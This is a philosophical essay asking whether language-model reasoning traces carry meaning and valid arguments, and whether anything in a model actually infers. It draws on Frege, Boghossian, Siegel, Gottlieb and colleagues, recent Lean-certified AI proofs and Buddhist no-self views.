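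This has the odd result that nobody can misunderstand a language model. Readers can only choose more or less useful pretences, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend whichever is likely to teach readers the most. Someone who took "the change is £2" in Ana's trace to be about a rise in price would have chosen a less useful pretence but made no mistake. Whether the trace contained a valid argument would then depend on which pretence each reader chose.

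Ersatz meaning explains well enough why the outputs seem meaningful, but it is less good at explaining why people learn things from them. If Sita pretends that the ant speaks English, she will find out about the window only by luck, but people who do the same with a chatbot often learn a great deal. Since the pretence is the same, the difference must lie in how the text was produced. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that training makes a model's strings match the facts when read as ordinary English. But then the English reading has a special connection to how the strings were produced, which makes it look like more than one pretence among many.

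### What a photocopy inherits

On a rival account, that connection gives the text itself a meaning, though a borrowed one. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses. They imagine a page that falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and flies into a malfunctioning photocopier, which copies it. Nobody intended the copy, but the word "Shakespeare" on it still refers to the poet because of its causal link to what the biographer wrote. They call this derivative meaning, as opposed to basic meaning, which by their definition can come only from something with beliefs, desires and intentions.

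A language model mostly writes sentences that nobody has written before, so copying alone can't explain how its text has meaning. Lederman and Mahowald start with a program that picks single words at random from human text. Each word keeps its meaning, as it would on a photocopy. But if the words happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the result is a fluke, which they compare to sand dunes that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence. Their next program takes a human sentence and swaps the names in it. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false and which perhaps nobody has ever considered. They still count it as meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the original sentence's structure.

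Grammatical structure is not always enough to give a text meaning, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model has to carry over intelligibility from the text it learned from. Their rough test is whether a model trained on intelligible text would write intelligible text and one trained on gibberish would write gibberish. Modern language models seem to pass.

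Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer by imagining a community that speaks English*, a language with English syntax but wildly different meanings. If the training data contained the same strings, the model would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that models respond to the statistics of strings, not to their intelligibility.

A mild version of English*, in which "pens" means pears and everything else is as in English, shows what is wrong with the test. A photocopier would make the same marks from a receipt in either language, but the copy would be about pens in English and pears in English*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful, so a process can pass on meaning even if it is insensitive to the difference between the two languages. The test doesn't remove intelligibility either, because speakers of English* understand their own texts.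 To remove it and keep the strings, one would need training data that nobody wrote, such as marks left on beaches by an implausibly long series of waves. A model trained on that data would produce the same sentences but inherit no meaning, just like a photograph of the ant's trail. Derivative meaning depends on the history of the text, as Lederman and Mahowald hold.

In the language where "pens" means pears, Ana's trace is about fruit, but its conclusion still follows because "twelve", "threes" and "so" have the same meanings as before. The argument would fail in a language where "so" meant *although*, but it is hard to see why speakers of that language would write the same sums.

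Lederman and Mahowald's own doubts about derivative meaning come from invented names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure and state facts about that person under a made-up name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model had no earlier use to copy. The simplest explanation may be that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs and intentions if they explain its behaviour well, that would be evidence that the model has some.

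Mathematical traces often introduce new names, as in "let *c* be the cost of the pens". These names are easier to account for than "Marion Starlight", which came with no definition. The name *c* can get its reference from the phrase "the cost of the pens", whose words have a history in English. Derivative meaning therefore covers most of what a written argument needs, even if it does not cover everything a model can write.

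### Arguments without thinkers

If the sentences of a trace say something true or false, whether the last one follows from the others does not depend on anyone's intentions. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, gave the classic defence of this independence in his essay "The Thought" (1918). By a thought he meant what a sentence says, not an episode in someone's mind. A headache needs a bearer, and nobody else can have yours. If the Pythagorean theorem were like a headache, each person would have a different one, and two people who seemed to disagree about it would be talking about different things. Frege concluded that the theorem needs no bearer and was true before anyone thought of it, much as a planet existed before anyone saw it. *Philosophy and the Vision of Language* notes that the philosophers Bolzano and Lotze had already separated what is thought from the psychological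 event of thinking it.

On Frege's view, people discover arguments as they discover planets, so a text can express an argument that nobody has found yet. Many philosophers are reluctant to accept a realm of thoughts that is neither mental nor physical, but Frege's point about disagreement requires only that two people can consider the same claim. That point does not explain which marks express which thoughts, however, so it does not settle whether the ant's marks express an argument.

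In his 1967 lecture "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", Karl Popper extended the idea from thoughts to printed matter. He imagined a computer that prints tables of logarithms, which libraries keep even though nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper held that each figure still contains knowledge in an objective sense because somebody could read and understand it, just as a bird's nest is still a nest even if no bird ever lives in it.

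Popper's logarithm tables resemble the till from the first section. People designed the program and the notation, so the figures have at least derivative meaning, and a table can correctly give a logarithm that nobody has thought of. The tables show that a text can contain truths nobody has considered, but an argument also needs steps, and a table lists only results.

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman stressed that the logical relation between the steps of an argument is different from the mental process of taking them. The rules of logic specify what implies what, but not what anyone should believe. Suppose Ana believes that the pens cost £8, and that if they cost £8, she will get £2 back. Her beliefs imply that she will get £2. If the cashier then gives her £3, she should doubt one of her premises rather than insist on the conclusion. The implication still holds, but she now reasons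 from the false conclusion back to the premises. People who construct proofs also often work backwards from the conclusion, so the steps on the page need not be in the order in which anyone thought of them. Harman wanted to stop philosophers from treating logic as a theory of reasoning. His distinction also means that a page of valid steps is not, by itself, a record of anyone changing their mind.

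For mathematics, the logician Per Martin-Löf and the philosopher Göran Sundholm drew a similar distinction within the word "proof". It can mean the act by which someone comes to know a theorem, or a mathematical object, as definite as a number. In Martin-Löf's type theory, $p : P$ says that the object $p$ is a proof of the proposition $P$. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a pair of proofs and reverses them:

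$$\lambda (a, b).\,(b, a) \;:\; (A \wedge B) \to (B \wedge A)$$

A computer can check this without any insight, by confirming that $a$ proves A and $b$ proves B, so that the pair $(b, a)$ proves "B and A". For Martin-Löf, the proof object is enough to make the proposition true, but nobody knows that it is true until someone has performed the act of proving it.

### A proof that a computer checked first

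The proof checker Lean uses a related type theory. A user states a theorem in Lean's formal language and supplies an object, and Lean checks whether the object is a proof of the theorem. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used Lean to certify a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing theory that had been open since 2008.

The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose values stay between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

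$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

Flipping $x_4$ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of $x_3$ is 0.01. Flipping $x_1$ matters only when $x_2$ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. The theorem says that some bit always has a substantial influence, however many bits there are:

$$\max_i \text{Inf}_i(f) \ge \left(\frac{v}{d}\right)^{c}$$

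Here $v$ is the variance of the polynomial's values, $d$ is its degree and $c$ is a fixed constant. A polynomial of this kind gives the probability that a quantum computer will answer yes. An ordinary computer can estimate that probability for most inputs by reading influential bits one after another. So a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer.

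PSI's system, which ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. Aaronson (2026), one of the two people who had posed the problem, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood the proof. He thought it was correct because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone over it and understood it.

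In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein released a proof of the same conjecture, then retracted it. Aaronson reports in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that Paata Ivanishvili had found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma. Keller and Klein had certainly inferred the conjecture, but their steps did not prove it. The steps in the 2026 file do prove it, but it is unclear whether anything inferred the conclusion when the system produced them.

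The certificate establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms by Lean's rules. That depends only on the contents of the file, so Lean would accept the same file even if waves had produced it, like the poem in Knapp and Michaels's example. The certificate also counts against the idea that machine-written text has only an imitation of meaning. A reader who took the file for a proof of some other theorem would be wrong, because Lean's designers gave its language definite rules and those rules apply to the file.

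Lean cannot determine whether the formal statement is the one Aaronson and Ambainis had in mind. If a definition contains a mistake, a correct proof could establish the wrong theorem, so people have to read the definitions. According to the Ukrainian news report *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (InternetUA, 2026), the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied the Lean version and Jim Halverson checked the proof further. Halverson helped lead PSI's effort, so he was not an outside checker. People also have to make sure that Lean has checked anything at all. In an exchange with Washburn on the Lean community's forum (Washburn and Böving, 2025), Böving pointed out that the main file of Washburn's project on another famous problem, P versus NP, was empty.

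The experts who read PSI's proof included Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had settled a special case of the question in August. They told PSI that the proof brings several lines of earlier work together "in a rather magical way", and they wrote their own exposition. They performed the act that Martin-Löf and Sundholm distinguish from the object when they followed the steps to the conclusion. Aaronson also inferred that the conjecture was true, but his premises were about Lean and the experts.

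If Knapp and Michaels are right and the system had no intentions, the file contained no argument until somebody read it. That fits badly with the fact that its readers were trying to find out how the proof worked and could have got it wrong. At least for formal texts, this favours Frege and Popper.

A proof can be certified before any human has understood it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that no human seemed to have understood it yet. The following month Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it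 at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

So on the day after its release, the Unique Games proof was apparently a valid argument whose conclusion no human had reached through its steps. Whether the model had done so depends on what happened inside it as it wrote, and Lean would have certified the proof either way.

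## What does it take to infer, and does a language model do it?

A valid argument on a page doesn't show that anyone drew its conclusion, so whether a language model's written reasoning has a reasoner depends on what drawing a conclusion involves. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, notes that philosophers agree that accepting the premises must cause a thinker to accept the conclusion, and that this causal link is not enough. His example is a depressed man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second because of what it is about, but the man isn't inferring the second from the first.

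### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian finds the missing element in Frege, who describes inferring as making a judgement "because we are cognisant of other truths as providing a justification for it". Read literally, this covers only good inferences from true premises, but people also infer badly and from false premises. Boghossian's weaker "taking condition" requires only that the person inferring take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. The depressed man doesn't meet this condition, because he doesn't take his own enjoyment to be evidence of suffering elsewhere.

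A pupil who works out Ana's change meets the condition if she takes the £8 cost and the £10 payment to support the answer £2, and gives that answer for that reason. If the cost had merely made "£2" pop into her head, she would have had the same premises and conclusion without inferring the conclusion from the premises.

Few people consciously think about support when they count their change. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, allows for this with a graded scale of human inference. For Ana's problem, the levels might look like this:

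| Level | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | The thinker asks what follows, sees that the premises support the conclusion and knows why they do | A pupil asks what the prices imply, sees that the change must be £2 and can explain why she subtracted |
| 1.75 | The same, but the thinker doesn't know which principle makes the step a good one | She sees that it must be £2 but can't explain why |
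| 1.5 | The conclusion comes at once, with no conscious thought about support | She reads "£8" and thinks "£2 change" |
| 1.25 | The same, in a child who may be unable to think about support at all | A small child playing shop thinks "two left for Ana" |

Boghossian holds that at the lower levels the thinker still takes the conclusion to have support, but tacitly. Similarly, someone who has used a phone for a year unlocks it while thinking about other things, but can still recall the steps if it doesn't respond. He also observes that "so" is always appropriate before the conclusion of an inference, however quick, and asks what the word could mean except that the speaker takes the conclusion to have support.

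Boghossian insists that inferring requires taking because he links inferring to responsibility. When you infer, you make the premises your reason for the conclusion. Other people can then judge whether that reason is good and hold you responsible for reasoning well or badly. Nobody blames you for bad digestion, because you don't control it. Boghossian concludes that inferring must be a mental action, which the thinker could have done differently had she thought it desirable. This excludes the processing in a person's visual system and, in his view, whatever happens in the minds of animals. It also excludes machines, since at best people hold a machine's designers, builders or users responsible.

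Boghossian's account of inference leads quickly to the view that a model's written reasoning has no reasoner. But he says openly that he is stipulating the sense of "inference" that matters for judging how rational a person is, and he accepts that machines may undergo transitions that depend on the content of their states. People's current habits of blame are also weak evidence about what a machine can do. The requirement of control is harder to answer. A model that wrote "£2" could have written "£3", but perhaps only in the sense that the random draw could have gone differently. Boghossian requires an alternative that the thinker could have chosen because she thought it better, which chance doesn't provide.

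### What the Tortoise would say about the change

In Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Suppose the argument is about Ana:

- A: The pens cost £8.
- B: Ana pays £10.
- Z: Her change is £2.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept C, the further claim that if A and B are true, Z is true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook with the other premises, but the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then has to ask for D, the claim that if A, B and C are true, Z is true. The list of premises grows forever, and the Tortoise never reaches the conclusion.

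If taking A and B to support Z just means believing C, the pupil is in the same position. She now has three premises, and the taking condition requires her to take all three to support Z. Boghossian replies that taking comes from an immediate impression that the conclusion follows, and is not an ordinary belief. He says it can guide her without a further inference, just as a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left doesn't have to work out, when it does, that he should now play one. *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology* (Melis 2026) reports an objection by Marcus to replies of this kind. Marcus objects that such an impression still amounts to accepting that the premises support the conclusion, so if the inference needed something to justify it, the impression does too.

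Hlobil (2019), in *Inferring by Attaching Force*, escapes the regress by treating the taking and the inferring as one act. He also gives a reason to doubt that taking is a belief. When the mathematician G. H. Hardy mentioned that his taxi had been number 1729, Srinivasa Ramanujan replied that this was the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways:

$$1729 = 1^3 + 12^3 = 9^3 + 10^3$$

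Suppose Ramanujan saw this in a single step and assured Hardy that it followed. Hardy could have believed him, but he would still have been unable to take the step himself, and could only have used Ramanujan's word as an extra premise.

A reasoning trace is like Achilles's notebook. A model could add "If the pens cost £8 and Ana pays £10, the change is £2" and then "This follows by subtraction", but these would only be more lines. If there is any inferring, it happens in whatever produces one line from the others. A pupil's exercise book doesn't show a taking either, so the lack of a visible one in a trace is no evidence for the subject claim. Hlobil's example suggests the more specific worry that a model has learned from text only what people say follows from what, and is therefore in Hardy's position. But Hlobil accepts that teaching can bring a pupil to see a step for herself, even when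 much of it consists of telling her what follows. Training on thousands of problems might do something similar for a model.

### Inferring without taking

McHugh and Way (2016) argue in *Against the Taking Condition* that philosophers should give up the condition. Young children and animals seem able to reason, but it is doubtful that they have the concept of one thing supporting another. It is also hard to explain what makes a taking rational, or how it moves a thinker to the conclusion, without starting Carroll's regress. McHugh and Way think the evidence for the condition can be explained without it. For example, the pupil may differ from the depressed man because she is following a rule, and the word "so" may mark an inference without indicating any thought about support.

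McHugh and Way keep a weaker requirement. A pupil who infers the change from the cost commits herself to the cost supporting her answer, even if she never thinks about it, and she would be irrational to add that the cost has nothing to do with the change. They also regard inferring as something a person does with an aim, such as finding out what is true. A trace can easily avoid contradicting its own steps, but it is harder to tell whether a model has an aim. DeepSeek's aim in training R1-Zero was to get right answers, and this may or may not have become the model's aim too.

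Experiments on apes support the point about animals. Melis describes a task in which an ape sees food go behind a screen that hides two cups, but can't see which cup it goes into. The experimenter then shows the ape that one cup is empty. Many apes immediately choose the other, as if they had reasoned "this one or that one, not this one, so that one". Melis keeps the taking condition but makes it less demanding. The ape may just feel that the step is right, which prompts it to go ahead, whereas feeling uncertain would make it hesitate. A feeling doesn't assert anything, so it isn't another premise and the regress doesn't begin. In a language model, the nearest equivalent would be an internal error signal that made it stop and check. The probability of the next token is not that signal, because a token can be probable for reasons unrelated to whether the step is right.

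Siegel's *Inference without Reckoning* argues that people can infer without being able to tell what they are responding to. Suppose you are queuing at the post office and it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her expression and the way she handles the parcels, but you couldn't name any of these. Siegel counts this as inference because your belief is only as reasonable as the information behind it. If the clerk's careful movements are a poor guide to kindness, your belief has a poor basis. A shop assistant who glances at Ana's pens and her £10 note and thinks "about two pounds back" may be inferring in the same way.

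Siegel doesn't define the kind of response that makes a transition an inference, but she contrasts it with several other ways one thought can lead to another. One is "mental jogging", a term she adapts from John Broome, in which a mind moves between thoughts without responding to anything. Someone might think "Sixteen people fit in this room" and then "Sixteen days till the next full moon" because of the rhythm. The concept of salt might also call up the concept of pepper, whatever the person was thinking about salt.

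A trace could arise in similar ways. A model might write "So the change is £2" because many sums about shopping end like that, because "£2" has already appeared in the question, or because small amounts often follow the word "change". In none of these cases would the model be responding to the information that the pens cost £8. If it were, its answer would vary with the cost, so that a cost of £7 led to £3. A till also meets this condition, but Siegel further requires the information to belong to a subject whose conclusions can be reasonable or unreasonable.

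### Logical rules and stranded giraffes

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) try to explain in purely psychological terms how inferring differs from associating. They cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012), who showed people a statement of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds and then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to notice. Flashing p made the conclusion q come more readily, but flashing q did not have the same effect on p, although an ordinary association between the two should work in both directions. The participants seem to have followed a rule of logic without being aware of it.

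Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a step of this kind a bare inferential transition. It has to meet three conditions:

- Both mental states have parts in a definite structure, as a sentence does and a photograph does not.
- The architecture of the mind contains a rule that leads from one state to the other because of their structure, whatever they are about.
- No other factor is responsible for the transition.

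In this sense, the architecture contains a rule if a state that fits the rule's "if" part will produce a state that fits its "then" part unless something goes wrong, such as a memory failure or a blow to the head. The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule, so the rule doesn't become an extra premise for Achilles to write down. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether the thinker follows the rule or only some part of her does.

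The rule must be a rule of logic, and no such rule leads from "The pens cost £8" to "The change is £2". On this account, a pupil who infers the change must also think, consciously or not, "If the pens cost £8, the change is £2". With $P$ for the cost and $Q$ for the change, the rule called modus ponens then applies:

$$P, \quad P \to Q \quad \Rightarrow \quad Q$$

If she goes straight from the cost to the change without that thought, she has only associated the two. Ana's trace doesn't contain the conditional either, but what matters is whether something inside the network serves the same function.

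Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, cite studies suggesting that transformers combine parts only somewhat systematically and don't bind variables, meaning they don't hold a place such as "x" open for different items. If so, transformers may lack the structured states that a bare inferential transition requires. This isn't settled, because the models in those studies were older than today's reasoning models. Gottlieb and colleagues add that structured states would not be enough, because the structure would also have to cause the transition.

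Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also recognise a richer kind of inference, in which the thinker is disposed to endorse the step. They imagine a logician who rejects modus ponens in her theory but whose mind still follows it. She makes the bare transition but, unlike most people, wouldn't think "P, therefore Q". A model's readiness to write "therefore" might be a sign of a disposition to have that thought, but it isn't the same thing.

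On Cameron Buckner's account (2019), the simplest form of inference is a refined kind of association, which needs no logical rules. A thinker classes a new case with old ones because it is similar to them. Gottlieb and colleagues summarise his example of a group of lions that hunt giraffes. Lions usually avoid giraffes, which can kick them, but this group has learned from experience that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. When a lioness sees a giraffe in the sand, she judges that the situation is like the earlier ones, and acts. If the sand is slightly too shallow to trap the giraffe's legs, she has made a bad inference and the giraffe kicks her in the head.

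Buckner was writing about choosing actions, but Gottlieb and colleagues assume a similar account applies to forming beliefs. A pupil who has done fifty problems about change may recognise Ana's as another of the same sort and know what to do. This is the account a language model could most easily satisfy, since it learned everything it can do by training on examples. But the similarity has to be of the right kind. The lioness classes together situations in which a giraffe can't kick. A model might class together problems in which someone pays more than the price, or only problems whose wording resembles Ana's. Rewording the question would help to show which it does.

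### Being held to what one has said

Robert Brandom holds that reasoning takes place largely between people. As Muhammad explains in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Brandom thinks that anyone who asserts something takes on a commitment, and other people keep score by working out what else the speaker is now committed to, whether she is entitled to the commitment, and what it rules out. The answers depend on her other commitments. "It's red" supports "it's ripe" if the berry is a raspberry, but "it's unripe" if it is a blackberry.

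A pupil who infers that Ana's change is £2 takes on a commitment of this kind, and the cost entitles her to it. If she also says that Ana could have paid with a £5 note, her teacher can point out the conflict, and she has to withdraw something. So Brandom's account requires a subject whom others can hold to what she has said.

Muhammad tested a chatbot against this standard in November 2025 by asking Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model opposed a ban, partly because AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort". Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies had found that the companions worsen users' mental health. The model acknowledged the conflict and said a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread, but it never said its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing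 a revision than at making one.

The test consisted of three prompts in one conversation, and as Muhammad acknowledges, people hedge in much the same way. A conditional answer was also reasonable, because nobody had shown the model any actual studies. In arithmetic, models often do withdraw a claim as plainly as Muhammad wanted, for example by writing "Wait, that's wrong" in a trace. The harder problem for a model is that commitments last. A pupil who gives the wrong change on Monday may have to answer for it on Tuesday, but a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations carries no commitments over from them.

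### An argument that ChatGPT does not think

None of these accounts was designed to show that language models don't infer. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, offer an argument that does aim at this result, since inferring is a form of thinking:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid because its premises imply that if ChatGPT thought, it would be both rational and not rational. Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with.

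According to Gottlieb and colleagues, the second premise rests on the claim that any beliefs ChatGPT starts from are about statistical patterns among tokens. If it believes that "£2" is a likely continuation of Ana's question and concludes that Ana's change is £2, it has confused a string of characters with an amount of money. Philosophers call this a use-mention fallacy, and ChatGPT would be committing it all the time. Stoljar and Zhang concede that its conclusions might also be about tokens, in which case its inferences could be correct. They think this does little to help anyone who believes that ChatGPT reasons about the world. But the second premise would then be false, and Stoljar and Zhang could conclude at most that ChatGPT doesn't think about money. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also assumed that ChatGPT's beliefs are all about tokens, and that assumption is no better supported here.

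Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise. A pupil who makes a bad inference in their homework has still made an inference. Incorrect inferences count as inferences on Boghossian's account, since people can wrongly take one thing to support another. They also count on Buckner's, as the lioness example shows. So if ChatGPT were irrational in the sense of inferring badly, it would still be thinking.

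This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Stoljar and Zhang, who were imagining something that *never* responds correctly to its evidence. They hold that it is better not to regard such a thing as a thinker at all. One wrong answer in a pupil's homework is a mistake because her other answers show that she is doing arithmetic. If every line were unrelated to the one before, her teacher might well doubt that she was inferring anything. The first premise therefore has some force against a system whose steps are all unconnected, but little against R1-Zero, which got most of its competition problems right, unless all its apparent inferences were really bad inferences from facts about tokens.

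### Do models only associate?

Gottlieb and colleagues also doubt that language models infer. They assume for the sake of argument that models have mental states about the world, and ask how one such state leads to the next. They argue that if models think at all, they probably only associate one thing with another, so their thinking is neither rational nor irrational.

Their test depends on what can break the link between two states. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, will feel sick when she smells it again. Learning that the fish had been poisoned and that lutefisk is otherwise harmless won't stop the nausea. Associations weaken through extinction, in which one thing repeatedly appears without the other, as when a bell keeps ringing and no food comes. They also change through counterconditioning, which attaches the opposite value to something, as when a shock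 collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. If only these methods, and not reasons, can directly change a link, it is probably an association.

Gottlieb and colleagues apply the test to four ways of changing what a language model does:

- **Further training on text** works like extinction. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will put "furiously" after "sleep", but will gradually stop doing so if engineers go on to train it on Wikipedia.
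- **Training on people's ratings** works like counterconditioning. If a model tells users "that's a stupid question", low scores will teach it to stop.
- **Changing the temperature** isn't aimed at any particular link. It resembles putting electrodes into a brain, which would disrupt inferences and associations alike.
- **Conversation** looks like giving reasons, but they argue that it is not rational persuasion.

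The comparison between training and conditioning is fair but limited, because a method of teaching doesn't determine what the learner acquires. Pupils whose teacher rewards right answers with stickers may learn to subtract. The test requires that *only* conditioning can change the link, so the result depends on whether conversation can change it too.

Given a prompt in which 1 goes to 3, 2 goes to 5 and 3 goes to 7, a model will say that 4 goes to 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this case is difficult and doesn't look much like associative learning. Their main argument is that a model can't acquire a new belief, because its beliefs would be in its weights, which don't change during a conversation. If a user points out that Baltimore is not in Texas, that is a reason for the model to stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas, but it is the model's own reason only if the model believes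 it.

They also consider whether a prompt could persuade a model rationally by directing its attention. Following Siegel's earlier work, they reply that attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it, as when a prejudiced employer infers which parts of a CV to look at. We would therefore have to know whether a model infers before we could know whether its attention is open to rational criticism.

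### A trace that corrects itself

Suppose a model answers Ana's question like this: "Twelve pens are five threes. Five threes cost £10. So there is no change. Wait, five threes are fifteen. Twelve is four threes, which cost £8. So the change is £2." The model's weights did not change between the two conclusions, but it replaced the first with the second after writing down a good reason to do so.

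The argument from fixed weights doesn't apply to that reason. If models have beliefs in their weights, "five threes are fifteen" is very likely among them. The model would only have to apply that belief to the mistake, not acquire it during the trace. People often correct themselves this way, by remembering something they already knew.

The cost of Ana's pens, by contrast, was not in the weights beforehand. But a thinker can use information without storing it for later. Someone who cannot form new long-term memories because of a brain injury can still work out her change, even if she has forgotten the sum ten minutes later. Boghossian distinguishes standing beliefs, which a person keeps in memory, from the judgements she makes at a particular moment, and he describes inference as a step from one such judgement to another. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count these momentary judgements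 as thoughts. In a model, their counterpart would be the vectors it computes for the text so far. These vectors change as the trace grows, and they affect every later token.

The correction also differs from the lutefisk example. The nausea continues even though the person knows that lutefisk is harmless, and it would take many harmless meals to remove it. After reading once that £2 buys four pens, not three, a model can immediately write that twelve cost £6 and that the change is £4. It may repeat its original mistake in the next conversation because it forgets, but a forgetful person can still be open to persuasion each time.

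The argument about attention also helps Gottlieb and colleagues less than they need. If nobody can tell whether a prompt persuades a model rationally without first knowing whether the model infers, then nobody can rule out rational persuasion either. They conclude that conversation with a model doesn't change the evidence. But their test classes a link as an association only if reasons can't change it, and they haven't shown that reasons can't. Whether the model infers is therefore still an open question, and their argument doesn't make either answer probable.

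But the self-correcting trace doesn't prove that the model responded to a reason. Training may have taught it to write "Wait" and then a different answer, whatever comes in between. To find out, a researcher could replace "five threes are fifteen" with "today is Tuesday" and see whether the model still changed its answer. If it did, the model wasn't responding to the words after "Wait" as a reason, and the correction was closer to Siegel's mental jogging. If only relevant considerations affected the answer, each in the way it should, it would be hard to maintain that the model was merely associating.

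### Demanding and less demanding accounts

The subject claim is probably true of current models on the accounts that demand the most of a subject. It is doubtful that any model controls its steps in Boghossian's sense, or that anyone can hold it to its commitments as Brandom's account requires. On McHugh and Way's account, the model would also need an aim of its own. But a defender of the no-reasoner view who relies on Boghossian has to accept that the apes in the experiment with the cups don't infer either. It follows only that no one is answerable for the statement that Ana's change is £2. Something in the model could still have worked out the change, in whatever way an ape works out where the food is.

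Under the less demanding accounts, the answer depends on what happens in the network between "£8" and "£2". Siegel would require that the model have information about the cost and respond to it, and that its conclusion can be reasonable or unreasonable. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would require structured states connected by a logical rule, and Buckner would require a judgement that Ana's problem is relevantly like earlier ones. A model could meet Buckner's condition but not Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's. The trace could be the same in every case, so researchers would have to intervene on it or examine the network to tell which conditions the model meets.

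## Can there be inferring without anyone who infers?

Most philosophical accounts treat inference as something a thinker does. Boghossian calls it a mental action, and McHugh and Way think a person does it with an aim. But inferring is also an event, and some events happen without anyone or anything doing them. If inferring could be one of these, Ana's £2 might come from a real inference that nobody drew.

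### "It thinks"

René Descartes tried to doubt everything, found that he couldn't doubt that he was thinking, and concluded that he existed. The eighteenth-century physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg objected that introspection reveals only sensations, representations and thoughts. He wrote in a notebook entry, quoted in Merlo's *A defence of Lichtenberg*, "It thinks, we should say, just as we say, it lightnings." The "it" in "it lightnings" doesn't stand for anything that does the flashing.

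In *Lichtenberg's Point*, Hennig reads Lichtenberg as making a milder claim, that we are often the passive subjects of our thoughts. A pupil is passive in this way if she reads "£8" and "£2" comes to mind before she has tried to subtract. The thought is still hers, though, and only the bolder reading allows a thought that belongs to nobody.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume reported that he could find nothing simple and continuous in himself to call a self. He allowed that other people might be different, but suggested that most were "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions".

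A similar idea appears more than a thousand years earlier in the *Visuddhimagga*, a meditation manual by the fifth-century Buddhist monk Buddhaghosa. He quotes a verse by older teachers, translated by Ānandajoti (2011) in *Emptiness in the Visuddhimagga*. According to the verse, there is "no doer of the deed" and nobody who experiences its result, only "things that roll on".

Other Buddhist texts count against reading this as a denial that anyone ever acts, though it sounds like one out of context. In the *Milindapañhā*, a classic dialogue described in the blog post *Buddhaghosa on seeing things as they are (1)* (2018), people can speak of themselves by convention, although ultimately there is no person to find. In the *Attakārī Sutta*, which Nizamis translates, a brahman tells the Buddha that neither oneself nor anyone else does anything. The Buddha replies that he has never heard of such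 a view, and asks how a man who steps forward and back by himself could hold it.

On the view in the verse, deeds still have causes and results, but no owner apart from these. The same chapter opens, in Warren's *Buddhism in Translations*, with a monk who looks for the causes of mind and body as a doctor looks for the cause of a disease. Someone could take this view of the step from the cost of the pens to the change.

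### A life without "I"

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, sides with Lichtenberg against Descartes. He accepts that people exist, but thinks a person's existence consists in the existence of a brain and body and the occurrence of connected physical and mental events. If so, someone could describe every thought in a life, and every connection between those thoughts, without saying that anybody had them.

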